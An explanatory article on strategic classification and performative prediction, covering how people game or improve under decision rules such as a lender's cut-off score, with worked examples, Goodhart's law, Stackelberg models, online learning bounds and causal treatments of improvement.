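# How AI decision rules change the behaviour of the people they judge or act on

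## How a decision rule becomes an incentive

Banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and automated cars use them to decide whether to give way to someone at the kerb. Each system follows a decision rule, which maps what the system observes about a person or situation to what it does. A programmer may have written the rule by hand, or a learning algorithm may have fitted it to past data. Either way, people who have something at stake and some idea of the rule can, and often do, change their behaviour because of it.

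Two areas of computer science study how decision rules change behaviour. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers (rules that sort cases into categories) whose subjects spend effort or money altering their features to get a favourable result. Performative prediction is the wider study of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Safety researchers use the term risk compensation for the extra risk people take when a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. The mathematics differs between these fields, but in all of them people notice a rule and find that a different action now gives them a better result.

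### From the rule to the response

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so its rule approves or rejects applicants based on features that have tended to go with repayment in the past, such as income or a record of paying bills on time. An applicant who wants the loan therefore has reason to care about those features, whether or not they care about being a good borrower.

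To act on that reason, the applicant needs some belief about how the features count. Lenders seldom publish their rules, but people can still form a view of them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name, points out that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) mentions Uber drivers who have coordinated when they log on and off in order to move the app's surge prices.

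Then comes cost. Some features are cheap to change and others are nearly impossible to change. The manipulation cost is what it costs a person to change an observed feature by a given amount, in money, effort or time. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, writes a person's net benefit as a simple subtraction:

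net benefit = value of the result under the rule − cost of changing the features

The best response is whatever behaviour makes this number largest. That can mean doing nothing, if the person already has the result they want or if the result isn't worth the change.

When a rule adds up several features, the best response depends on how much effort each feature takes to improve relative to its weight. Suppose a point of income counts twice as much towards a loan as a point for account age, but takes five times as much effort to gain. Account age then raises the score more for the same effort. If the effort per point stays constant, Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a rational applicant puts all their effort into that one feature. If each further point takes more effort than the last, they spread their effort across features. This is awkward for the designer because the feature that changes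 most is the one that gives the applicant the best return on effort, which need not be the one that best predicts repayment.

A decision rule can become an incentive only if people can see the decision coming. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) states this condition for its model, which suits settings such as tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people are still choosing how to behave. The model does not suit rules about past criminal history or medical diagnoses, which people cannot go back and change in response to a classifier.

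### Four ways to respond

Gaming means changing what the rule observes without changing the quality it is meant to measure. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that finds in its data that pupils do better if their parents own many books, and starts using the number of books in admissions. Books are fairly cheap, so parents can fill an attic with unread ones without improving their child's prospects at school.

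Improvement is a response that does change the underlying quality. A student who studies harder to reach the admission threshold has the same selfish motive as the parents with the attic and also presents better features, but arrives at the school better prepared. The two cases differ in whether the quality the school cares about improved along with the features it measures, which can be hard to tell from the outside.

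People may also take more risks when a decision rule makes a risky act less dangerous. For example, a pedestrian who learns that a certain make of automated car always brakes for people in the road may step out in front of one more often and look less carefully first. The rule changes the pedestrian's behaviour even though there is no score to raise and nothing to fake.

Finally, people can avoid the system. A job-seeker who dislikes having software grade a recorded interview might apply only to firms that don't use it. The system will have no record of this person, so an employer who studied only the system's records could not tell that it had lost an applicant.

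One rule can cause several of these responses at once. If a university gives weight to class rank, some applicants will study more, others will switch to a school where they rank higher (as Podimata notes), and a few who think they have no chance will not apply.

### A lender with a cut-off score

In a simple example, a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with exactly one applicant at each whole score. Applicants whose original score is 60 or above will repay a loan, and the rest will not. The lender has learned this from past data, so it sets its cut-off at 60. If nobody changes their behaviour in response to the rule, it approves the 41 people who will repay and rejects the 60 who will not.

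Now suppose the applicants learn the cut-off. A loan is worth 10 to each of them, and each added point of score costs 1. They gain these points by gaming the score, for example by opening extra credit accounts, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

An applicant whose score *s* is below 60 must pay 60 − *s* to reach the cut-off and gets a loan worth 10 in return. The net benefit is 10 − (60 − *s*), or *s* − 50. This is 9 for an applicant at 59, 5 at 55 and −1 at 49, so the applicant at 49 does not move. An applicant at 50 breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent person does not move, but this example assumes that they do, a convention that keeps the numbers round. No one pays to go above 60, because a score of 61 brings the same loan.

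So everyone who scores from 50 to 59 buys enough points to reach 60. The ten of them spend 55 in total and receive loans worth 100 to them. The lender now approves 51 people, ten of whom will default. Eleven people now score exactly 60 and only one of them will repay, whereas before, the only person with that score repaid. If the points had come from something that makes people better at repaying, such as a steadier income, the same ten applicants might have raised their scores for the same reasons, and the lender would have gained up to ten good customers.

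### The rule that people believe in

The applicants in this example knew the real cut-off. Real applicants seldom have full information about the rule, a limitation of the standard models that Podimata acknowledges, so they respond to the rule they believe is in use. The table below shows what the same applicants do if they all believe the cut-off is 65, or all believe it is 55, while the lender still uses 60.

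| Own score | Believe 60 (correct) | Believe 65 | Believe 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–49 | stay, rejected | stay, rejected | buy up to 55, rejected |
| 50–54 | buy up to 60, approved | stay, rejected | buy up to 55, rejected |
| 55–59 | buy up to 60, approved | buy up to 65, approved | stay, rejected |
| 60–64 | stay, approved | buy up to 65, approved | stay, approved |

Someone at 62 who believes the cut-off is 65 spends 3 on points they don't need. Someone at 52 with the same belief gives up, although spending 8 would have got them a loan worth 10. If people instead believe the cut-off is lower than it is, the person at 57 feels safe, does nothing and is rejected, while the person at 47 pays 8 for points that still leave them short. Ebrahimi and colleagues find the same kinds of error in a richer model, where people misjudge the weights of several features instead of a single cut-off. Some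 overshoot or undershoot, some do nothing when they should have acted, and some make changes that don't help them.

Either mistake helps this lender, who makes ten bad loans when applicants know the rule, five when they think the cut-off is 65 and none when they think it is 55. The mistakes help because everyone whose own score is below the real cut-off is a bad risk. Ebrahimi and colleagues construct cases in which some people below the cut-off are qualified. Mistakes can then leave the firm worse off than if applicants had understood the rule and gamed it correctly, because qualified people give up or fall short while unqualified people overshoot and get in.

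In one user study, participants tended to underrate a rule's most important feature and overrate its least important one, and the errors grew when the rule had more features or more uneven weights. A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues used an app that mimicked digital credit applications and paid people if it guessed that they were high earners. According to the summary in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who could see the rule's coefficients tended to change their features in the right direction, though with a lot of variation between people. Those with only an opaque view of the rule often did not. Best response is therefore a useful benchmark and roughly describes how people with good information behave, but for people who are guessing, it describes what they attempt more than what they achieve.

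### Older statements of the idea

Economists and social scientists described this problem decades before Hardt and colleagues wrote about strategic classification. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists a paper that Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave at a Sydney conference in July 1975 as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. British research had found a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and in 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach that relied on it. The relation broke down within a couple of years, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, describes as troublesome. In an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law*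 (2018), he recalled that in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target. He also called the law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, arrived at a similar law at about the same time. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The distortion of the process goes beyond Goodhart's law. In one of Campbell's cases, a school experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on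 a test, and were found to be teaching the answers to specific test items. This made the scores meaningless and also took teaching time from the children. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied the reasoning that Goodhart's remark lacked. An economic model fitted to past data reflects the choices people made under the policies they expected at the time. If the policy changes, their best choices change, and so the model changes too. Lucas applied this to the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a better price for their own goods. Past data therefore show output rising with inflation. But permanently raising inflation does not increase output, because suppliers come to expect the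 higher rate.

A model can therefore forecast very well while policy stays the same and still be unreliable for predicting the effects of a new one. The lender's cut-off, for example, had a flawless record on applicants who did not know about it. Lucas also saw that responses become predictable only when people and forecasters share a view of the rule, so policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence". As the table above shows, the lender cannot work out who will buy points without knowing which cut-off the applicants have in mind.

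### What is new when the rule is learned

Much of the recent work restates these arguments in the language of machine learning, but the setting differs. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares prediction by learned models with economic forecasting, which Oskar Morgenstern declared hopeless in 1928 because a published forecast would alter the economy it described. That problem involved a single central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a learned model makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features, and so gives each person a different incentive. In the lender example, the applicant at 59 has a strong reason to act, the one at 50 hardly any, and the one at 30 none.

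The features a model uses can shift as well as the outcomes it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a bank that predicts who will default. Customers may change their payment patterns to look safer, which breaks the correlations the model learned. The bank may also charge customers with a high predicted risk more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

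Learning from data also affects which features end up in the rule. A fitting procedure gives weight to features that predicted well in the past, when people had no reason to manipulate them. The number of books in a home could be informative because parents had no reason to inflate it. A person writing an admissions rule by hand might ask how easily parents could buy books, but ordinary training doesn't include that step unless the designer adds it.

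Scale also matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an institution generally uses a model to make predictions for many people at the same time. A hundred loan officers with different habits are hard to game, because a trick that works on one may fail on the next. If one model replaces them all, the same trick works wherever the model is used, and applicants gather at the same point, as the ten do at a score of 60. If the lender then retrains the model on the data these applicants produced, the model learns from behaviour that the lender's own rule caused.

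When many people use a prediction at once, it can cause problems even if nobody is gaming it. For this reason, Kehrenberg and colleagues resist treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law. In their example, a navigation app predicts that a small country road will be the fastest way home from a concert, and enough drivers take its advice to jam the road. The drivers believed the prediction, and by acting on it together they made it false.

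## Gaming a classifier whose rule is known

The lender in the example set its cut-off at 60 without considering how applicants would respond. Hardt and colleagues use a Stackelberg game to model an institution that takes this response into account. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move first and the other side responds. They call the institution Jury and the person it classifies Contestant.

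### The game

Jury begins by publishing a classifier *f*, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. In the simplest version, Jury already knows the whole population, everyone's true label and what each change of features costs. A person with true features *x* then looks at the classifier and chooses which features *y* to show. The choice maximises the person's net benefit, which in this model is

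*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the manipulation cost of getting from *x* to *y*. Going from rejection to acceptance raises the first term from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. So a rejected person looks for the cheapest set of features that the classifier accepts, and moves there if the cost is below 2. Everyone else stays put. The 2 is only a choice of unit, and in the lender example the same gain is 10.

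Then Jury gets its score. If Δ(*x*) stands for the features that a person at *x* ends up showing, and *h*(*x*) for their true label, then

Jury's payoff = share of people for whom *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)

In the model, the true label depends only on a person's original features, so any change to them counts as gaming. The payoff also doesn't include what people spend on these changes. A rule that leads thousands of people to buy useless points scores as well as one that leads nobody to buy any, as long as both sort people equally accurately.

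Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the highest payoff that any classifier can reach. They did not use a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because both sides win when a good college admits a good student. Some early research on spam filters and intrusion detection had used zero-sum games.

### Raising the cut-off

Since no applicant will buy more than ten points, a cut-off of 60 gives a loan to everyone with an original score of 50 or more. The lender wants to lend only to applicants with an original score of 60 or more, so it should publish a cut-off of 70.

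With the cutoff at 70, the applicant at 60 has to pay 10 to reach it, which is exactly what the loan is worth, and does so. The applicant at 59 would have to pay 11, and doesn't. Everyone from 60 to 69 pays to reach 70, everyone at 70 or above already qualifies, and the lender approves exactly the 41 people who will repay.

| Published cut-off | Original scores that get a loan | Bad loans | Good applicants rejected | Correct decisions (of 101) |
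|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50–100 | 10 | 0 | 91 |
| 65 | 55–100 | 5 | 0 | 96 |
| 70 | 60–100 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| 75 | 65–100 | 0 | 5 | 96 |
| 80 | 70–100 | 0 | 10 | 91 |

If people who break even stay put, as Hardt and colleagues assume, the lender should publish a cut-off of 69 instead. Reaching it costs the applicant at 60 only 9, while the applicant at 59 would just break even and so stays put.

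With perfect sorting, the expense falls on people who will repay instead of people who will default. The ten people with scores from 60 to 69 spend 55 between them, the same total that the ten bad risks spent when the cut-off was 60.

The lender also has to commit to its cut-off. Once everyone has responded to a cut-off of 70, nobody shows a score from 60 to 69, so any cut-off from 60 to 70 would sort the submitted scores equally well. But if applicants expect the lender to drop back to 60, they will respond to 60. This is why the model has the institution commit first.

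The raised cut-off works this well because good and bad risks can add the same number of points to their scores and the good ones start higher. If people who are going to default could instead add 20 points, perhaps because they have fewer scruples about how, while good applicants could still add only 10, a cut-off of 70 would let in everyone who starts from 50 to 59. A cut-off of 80 would keep them out, but would also keep out the good applicants who start from 60 to 69. Every cut-off in between would also produce ten errors, so no cut-off would get more than 91 of the 101 decisions right.

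### Why separable costs make learning easy

Real applicants have many features, and a real institution has only a sample of past cases. In the more realistic version of the game, Jury knows the costs but has to learn the true labels from examples. Hardt and colleagues' main result is that Jury can do this efficiently if the cost function is separable, which means that it has the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

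The simplest separable cost function assigns a price to every set of features, and a person who changes their features pays the difference. A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. The costs in the lender example are also separable, since an applicant pays for the points between their current score and the one they want, and lowering the score is free.

Separability helps because the term *c*₂(*y*) does not depend on who is moving. Of all the sets of features that a classifier accepts, the one with the lowest *c*₂ is therefore the easiest for everybody to reach, and who can get in depends only on its *c*₂ value. Jury can replace any complicated classifier with the rule "accept every set of features whose *c*₂ is at least that value", and exactly the same people will get in. Jury then only has to learn a single number, the threshold.

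To find the threshold, Jury tries each possible value on its labelled examples, counts how many it would get wrong once everyone who can reach that value has done so, and keeps the value with the fewest errors. A lender with records of past applicants would find this way that a threshold of 70 makes no mistakes once applicants have raised their scores, even though 60 separates good risks from bad ones in its records.

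Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this method very probably comes as close as Jury likes to the strategic maximum. Their bound requires roughly 400,000 examples to be 95% sure of coming within ten percentage points of the maximum, though a real problem would probably need far fewer. More surprisingly, the result holds whatever pattern the true labels follow, even one that is computationally hard to learn when nobody is gaming. This is because gaming can make subtle patterns useless. If bad borrowers can copy some subtle pattern of card use without any effort, no classifier can become more accurate by using it, so Jury doesn't need to learn it. Losing such patterns also lowers the strategic maximum, so a classifier can come close to the maximum and still not be very accurate.

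*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that separable costs make it free to move between any two sets of features in at least one direction, and calls this unrealistic. Suppose a separable cost function weights a point of income and a point of account age equally. A person with a high income and a new account could then swap ten points of income for ten points of account age at zero cost, though real people cannot exchange salary for an older account.

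Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. They guessed what each change would cost a spammer, assuming for example that writing a longer message takes little effort but removing a link loses the revenue it would earn. They then deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs and had simulated spammers respond according to a different cost function, which was not even separable. The algorithm still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the set-up and found that an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 81% on unmanipulated data to about 54% once people could respond to it, when guessing would score 50%. Both experiments simulated the gaming, so they show how fragile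 an ordinary classifier is if spammers behave as the model assumes, but not whether real spammers do.

### Why arbitrary costs make it hard

Hardt and colleagues prove that, without separability, no efficient algorithm can always get very close to the strategic maximum unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of notoriously hard problems has fast solutions. This holds even if Jury knows everybody's true label and the costs are a metric, meaning that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct move.

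The proof needs only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2, so a move that costs 1.5 is worth making and one that costs 2.5 is not. When Jury accepts a set of features, it lets in everyone, good or bad, who already has those features or can get them at a cost of 1.5. Several sets may let in the same bad people, so accepting a second set can do less harm than accepting the first. The value of accepting each set therefore depends on which others Jury accepts, and Jury has to find a good combination instead of a single number. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a population in which Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution.

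This result concerns the worst case and very high precision, so it doesn't show that lenders face such costs. Hardt and colleagues also extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable functions, as when an applicant can choose the least costly of a few ways to game the classifier. The running time grows exponentially with the number of functions, so the algorithm is practical for two or three but not for hundreds.

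### Manipulation graphs

In the hardness proof, prices matter only because they determine which features each person can reach. Some later work drops the prices and represents the possible changes directly as a manipulation graph. Each node is a set of features, and an edge from one node to another means that a person with the first set can change to the second if it gets them accepted. In the lender example, each score has edges to the ten scores above it. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, say that graphs suit cases where experts can list the possible moves, such as the credit-related actions open to a loan applicant.

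On a graph, the institution wrongly rejects a good applicant if it accepts neither their own node nor any node they can reach. It wrongly accepts a bad applicant if it accepts at least one such node. The graph's maximum degree, written Δ (not to be confused with the response Δ(*x*) above), is the number of moves available from the best-connected node. It measures how much trouble strategic behaviour causes.

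Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, use these graphs to study a lender who learns on the job. Applicants arrive one at a time, in any order, possibly the worst one. Before each arrival the lender announces a rule, the applicant moves in response, and the lender sees only the features after the move. Later it finds out whether the applicant was a good risk. The measure of success is Stackelberg regret:

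regret = mistakes the lender made − mistakes the best single rule would have made if the same applicants had responded to *that* rule

Stackelberg regret takes into account how applicants would have responded to a different cut-off. Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 60 for all 101 applicants and makes ten mistakes. Judged by the scores they submitted, 61 seems the best cut-off, because it would have rejected all ten people who bought their way to 60 and only one honest applicant. Had the lender announced 61, though, the people from 51 to 59 would have bought one more point each, and it would have made nine bad loans. The right comparison is with 70, which would have led to no mistakes, so the Stackelberg regret is ten. Podimata reports a result by Chen and colleagues that in some settings, any algorithm that keeps either ordinary regret or Stackelberg regret low lets the other grow in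 proportion to the number of rounds.

Strategic applicants can also make a standard learning method, the halving algorithm, fail completely. The algorithm starts with a list of candidate rules, follows their majority vote at each step, and removes every candidate that gets a case wrong. If one of ten candidates is perfect and no applicant is strategic, the algorithm makes at most three mistakes.

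Now suppose there are ten credit cards, and each applicant holds at most one and can open or close a card in one move. The lender knows that the right rule is to approve the holders of one particular card, but not which card, so it has ten candidate rules. For each card, nine of the ten candidates reject its holders, so the majority rule approves nobody. When a good applicant with no card arrives, no move will help, so the applicant does nothing and the lender wrongly rejects them. Under any one of the candidates, the applicant would have opened the required card and got the loan. Since none of the candidates was wrong, halving eliminates none of them and will repeat the mistake with every such applicant.

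Ahmadi and colleagues show that no deterministic method (one that uses no randomness) can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes in general. In the card example that is nine, because each wrong guess rules out only one card. They also give an algorithm that uses the graph and makes at most on the order of Δ × ln(number of candidate rules) mistakes. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) defines a finer benchmark, the fewest mistakes any deterministic learner can guarantee for a particular graph and set of rules.

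### Learners that use chance

If a worst-case sequence of applicants can exploit a predictable lender, the lender might choose its rules at random instead. Ahmadi and colleagues found that the result depends on whether the lender draws a rule before or after the applicant moves. If applicants know only the odds of each rule and must move before the lender draws one, regret can still grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If the lender draws a rule and shows it to the applicant before the applicant moves, regret grows more slowly than the number of applicants, so the average regret per applicant shrinks towards zero. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the more open lender does better because showing the rule in effect lets the lender and the applicant cooperate against whoever is choosing the sequence of applicants.

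When no candidate rule is perfect, Ahmadi and colleagues' method gives the open lender regret on the order of *T*^(3/4) for *T* applicants, ignoring logarithms. Hutton and colleagues reduce this to the order of √*T*, the same as in ordinary online learning without gaming. For 10,000 applicants, ignoring constants as well, regret falls from 1,000 to 100.

Their method works because the lender sometimes learns an applicant's true features despite the gaming. If it approves everyone, nobody has a reason to change their features. If it rejects someone who knew the rule, that person must have had no change worth making, so the features they showed are their real ones. The lender can then work out how every candidate rule would have done with that applicant. Earlier methods relied on occasional rounds of approving everyone, which is an expensive way to gather information. Hutton and colleagues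 also use the rejections, which the lender makes anyway. Their method still has to approve everyone now and then, and they prove that a lender restricted to its list of candidate rules cannot in general match the √*T* rate.

Randomising helps less when one of the candidate rules is perfect. Hutton and colleagues construct a case in which a bad applicant can obtain every card except one, so the only safe rule is to approve holders of that card. Any other rule lets the applicant in, and the lender learns only that that rule was wrong. With enough applicants, no randomised method can beat the deterministic lower bound by more than a constant factor. For problems as small as the card example, that takes on the order of a hundred applicants. Randomising is worthwhile when there are many possible moves and relatively few applicants.

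All of these guarantees assume that the lender knows the graph. If it doesn't, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, according to earlier work that Hutton and colleagues cite. If the lender knows a family of graphs that includes the true one, the extra difficulty grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, according to a result Podimata describes.

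### What if the lender misjudges its applicants?

The cut-off of 70 assumes that people can profitably buy ten points. If a point costs 2, they can buy only five, and the lender wrongly rejects the good applicants from 60 to 64. If a point costs 0.5, they can buy twenty, and the lender makes ten bad loans. The raised cut-off still does better than the original 60 whenever people can buy more than five points, half of what the lender assumed. If they can buy fewer than five, the lender would have done better to ignore gaming and keep the cut-off at 60. Lenders therefore have a practical reason to estimate costs from data.

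The assumption that everyone responds optimally to the rule is harder to fix. If they did, a known cut-off would produce a spike of people exactly at the line and an empty stretch just below it, as in the lender example. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* compares this prediction with real scores. In 2003 many American lenders used a FICO credit score of 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, yet the distribution of scores in a dataset from that year was smooth. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can leave fake reviews. The FICO evidence is somewhat weak, since lenders also look at other information and don't all use the same cut-off.

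A third case in the paper helps to explain when spikes do appear. Scores on New York's high school exit exams used to bunch just above the pass marks because the teachers who marked the papers nudged pupils over the line. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. The teachers knew the pass marks and could set the scores themselves, while pupils who knew the pass marks could only study and hope to reach them. The applicants in the lender example are more like the teachers, because they can buy exactly the points they need.

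The problem remains if the model lets the effort of moving vary between people, because this changes who moves but not where they move to. If the model lets people respond approximately, they can overshoot, but it still predicts that nobody moves and falls short, which some participants in the Kenyan app experiment did.

These details matter because they change which cut-off is best. The paper proves that, for a single score and under mild conditions, the best cut-off under the standard model is at least as high as under any other model in a broad class. The class includes every model in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody is worse off when the cut-off falls. The table shows the effect in the lender example, now with ten applicants at each score, by counting the lender's mistakes at three cut-offs.

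| How applicants behave | Cut-off 60 | Cut-off 65 | Cut-off 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone best-responds | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Two in ten best-respond, eight never change anything | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Half believe the cut-off is 5 higher than it is, half 5 lower | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Nobody changes anything | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The raised cut-off works perfectly in the first row but is a bad idea in the other three. If most applicants never game the rule, the lender turns away many honest people scoring between 60 and 69 just to stop a few bad risks.

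As an alternative, the paper proposes a model called noisy response, in which each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true rule. The third row of the table shows a crude version. Some people overshoot, some fall short and some give up, so the spike and the gap both disappear. In the paper's simulations, the best cut-off falls as the errors grow and as more people ignore the rule. The model needs only one extra number, the typical size of the error, and becomes the standard model when that number is zero. But it doesn't explain where the errors come from, and it assumes they are equally likely in either direction.

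When people made errors in the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, they tended to spend too little time on what counted most. The study asked 100 people to divide ten hours of preparation between parts of a college application, and an accurate bar chart showed how much each part counted. With two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best division. With four parts of unequal weight, only 1 of 24 did. People in that group gave the most important part about four hours too few on average, and 18 of them spent time on the least important part, which deserved none. Participants earned a fixed hourly rate for a survey that took about five and a half minutes, so they had little reason to work the problem out, and people with a real loan at stake might do better. But they could all see the rule, so publishing a rule is not enough to produce best responses. Ebrahimi and colleagues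 also show that a firm can know about these errors, adjust its threshold to them and still do worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, use prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, to predict the direction of the errors. Their applicants feel losses more strongly than gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. Suppose only the first effect applies, and a cost feels 2.25 times as large as it is, the figure that Lv and colleagues use. A loan worth 10 then justifies buying only four points, and the cut-off that sorts everyone correctly is 64. A lender that expected rational applicants and chose 70 would turn away good applicants with scores from 60 to 65. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. Under-defence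 is the opposite error, when people move further than the rational model predicts and get past a rule that was not built to stop them.

Researchers trained one classifier to expect rational applicants and another to expect applicants who follow prospect theory, and tested both on six datasets. When simulated applicants behaved irrationally instead of rationally, the first classifier's accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the second was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first. With rational applicants the two were close, and the second was about three points worse on one dataset and about one point better on three others. The simulated irrational applicants had the same kinds of bias the second classifier was designed to expect, so its lead shows how much a lender can gain from modelling its applicants correctly, but it is not evidence that real applicants behave this way.

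## When adapting to the rule makes people better qualified

The lender in the running example gained nothing from the points that applicants bought, so its best policy was to set a cut-off that bad risks could not reach. But some ways of raising a credit score, such as Podimata's example of paying off old debts, also make a person more creditworthy. A lender would like its rule to encourage such changes. Whether the rule can do so depends on what causes repayment and on how much effort each way of raising the score takes.

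### Causes and companions

Suppose a university wants to admit the students who will perform best, and knows each applicant's study time, test score and school. In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. A simple diagram of this case has arrows from study time to both the test score and later performance. It also has arrows from family wealth, which the university cannot see, to both school prestige and later performance, because richer families can afford famous schools and can also support their children later.

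In past data, study time, test scores and school prestige would all predict later performance, but only study time causes it. An applicant who studies more gets a higher score and also does better at university. Memorising tricks for the test format raises only the score, and moving to a famous school raises only the prestige. In reality, a famous school may also teach better. Prestige would then affect performance too, but the past data might look much the same whether or not it did.

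Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal diagrams to define gaming and improvement formally. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may be more likely to contribute. Rewarding contributions makes applicants more skilled only if contributing builds skill, which the diagram shows as an arrow from contributions to skill.

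For a decision rule *f*, they define

*I*(*f*) = average outcome after people respond to *f* − average outcome before

If this number is positive, the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise, it incentivises gaming. If the ten applicants with scores from 50 to 59 reached the cut-off by finding steadier incomes, ten more people out of 101 would repay, so *I* would be about 0.1. If they reached it by opening extra credit accounts instead, *I* would be 0.

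A decision rule can make people better qualified even if it relies on a feature that doesn't cause the outcome. Suppose a steady income causes people to repay loans, while a clean payment record is only a sign that they will, and the lender looks only at the record. People can keep their record clean by juggling bills, but this is much easier with a steady wage. Miller and colleagues work out a case like this. Under one assumption about effort that fits their example, an applicant who improves only the record gets a net benefit of ¼, while one who raises both the record and the income by one unit gets ½. The applicant therefore raises both, and the higher income makes them more likely to repay.

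### Dividing effort between real work and cheating

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which kinds of effort a rule can bring about. In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions, and each action raises one or more features at a known rate. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and chooses how to turn the features into a score. The person then divides their effort to get the highest score.

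Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster than studying does, but studying raises both. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the final grade, assuming each extra hour adds as much as the last.

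| Weight of the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | copies homework |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | studies |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | cheats on the test |

Studying is the best choice at any weight between one third and two thirds, because it raises both marks and each kind of cheating raises only one.

Weighting the marks differently doesn't always get students to study. Suppose studying adds only 1 point per hour to each mark. The student could then replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left for more cheating. No weighting can prevent this, because the grade depends only on the marks, which are the same either way. In the original case, matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, so studying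 takes less time.

A rule can induce people to put all their effort into an action if and only if no combination of other actions produces features at least as good with less total effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when this condition holds, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the action. More complicated rules don't help, provided that better features never lower the score and there is always some feature worth improving. An efficient algorithm can find the weights. They depend on how much effort people have and how quickly returns diminish, but neither affects whether suitable weights exist.

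The same criterion applies to mixtures of actions. In the first version of the classroom, no rule can get a student to divide their time between cheating on the test and copying homework, because two hours split equally between them earns the same marks as an hour and a half of studying. A rule can get a student to mix studying with cheating on the test, but only at the weight where the two are equally worthwhile.

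*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) summarises the earlier work as finding that people improve only when improvement is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. In the classroom case, studying was not the fastest way to raise either mark, so efficiency has to be judged by the effect on the whole grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could use the same principle. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings both reviews and visitors, so a ranking that balances the two gives the restaurant more reason to improve.

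In the model, people always want a higher score, but a loan applicant can stop once they reach the lender's cut-off. People in the model also know exactly how the rule works and what their effort will achieve, which real applicants may not. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or the causal diagram.

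### The older multitask problem

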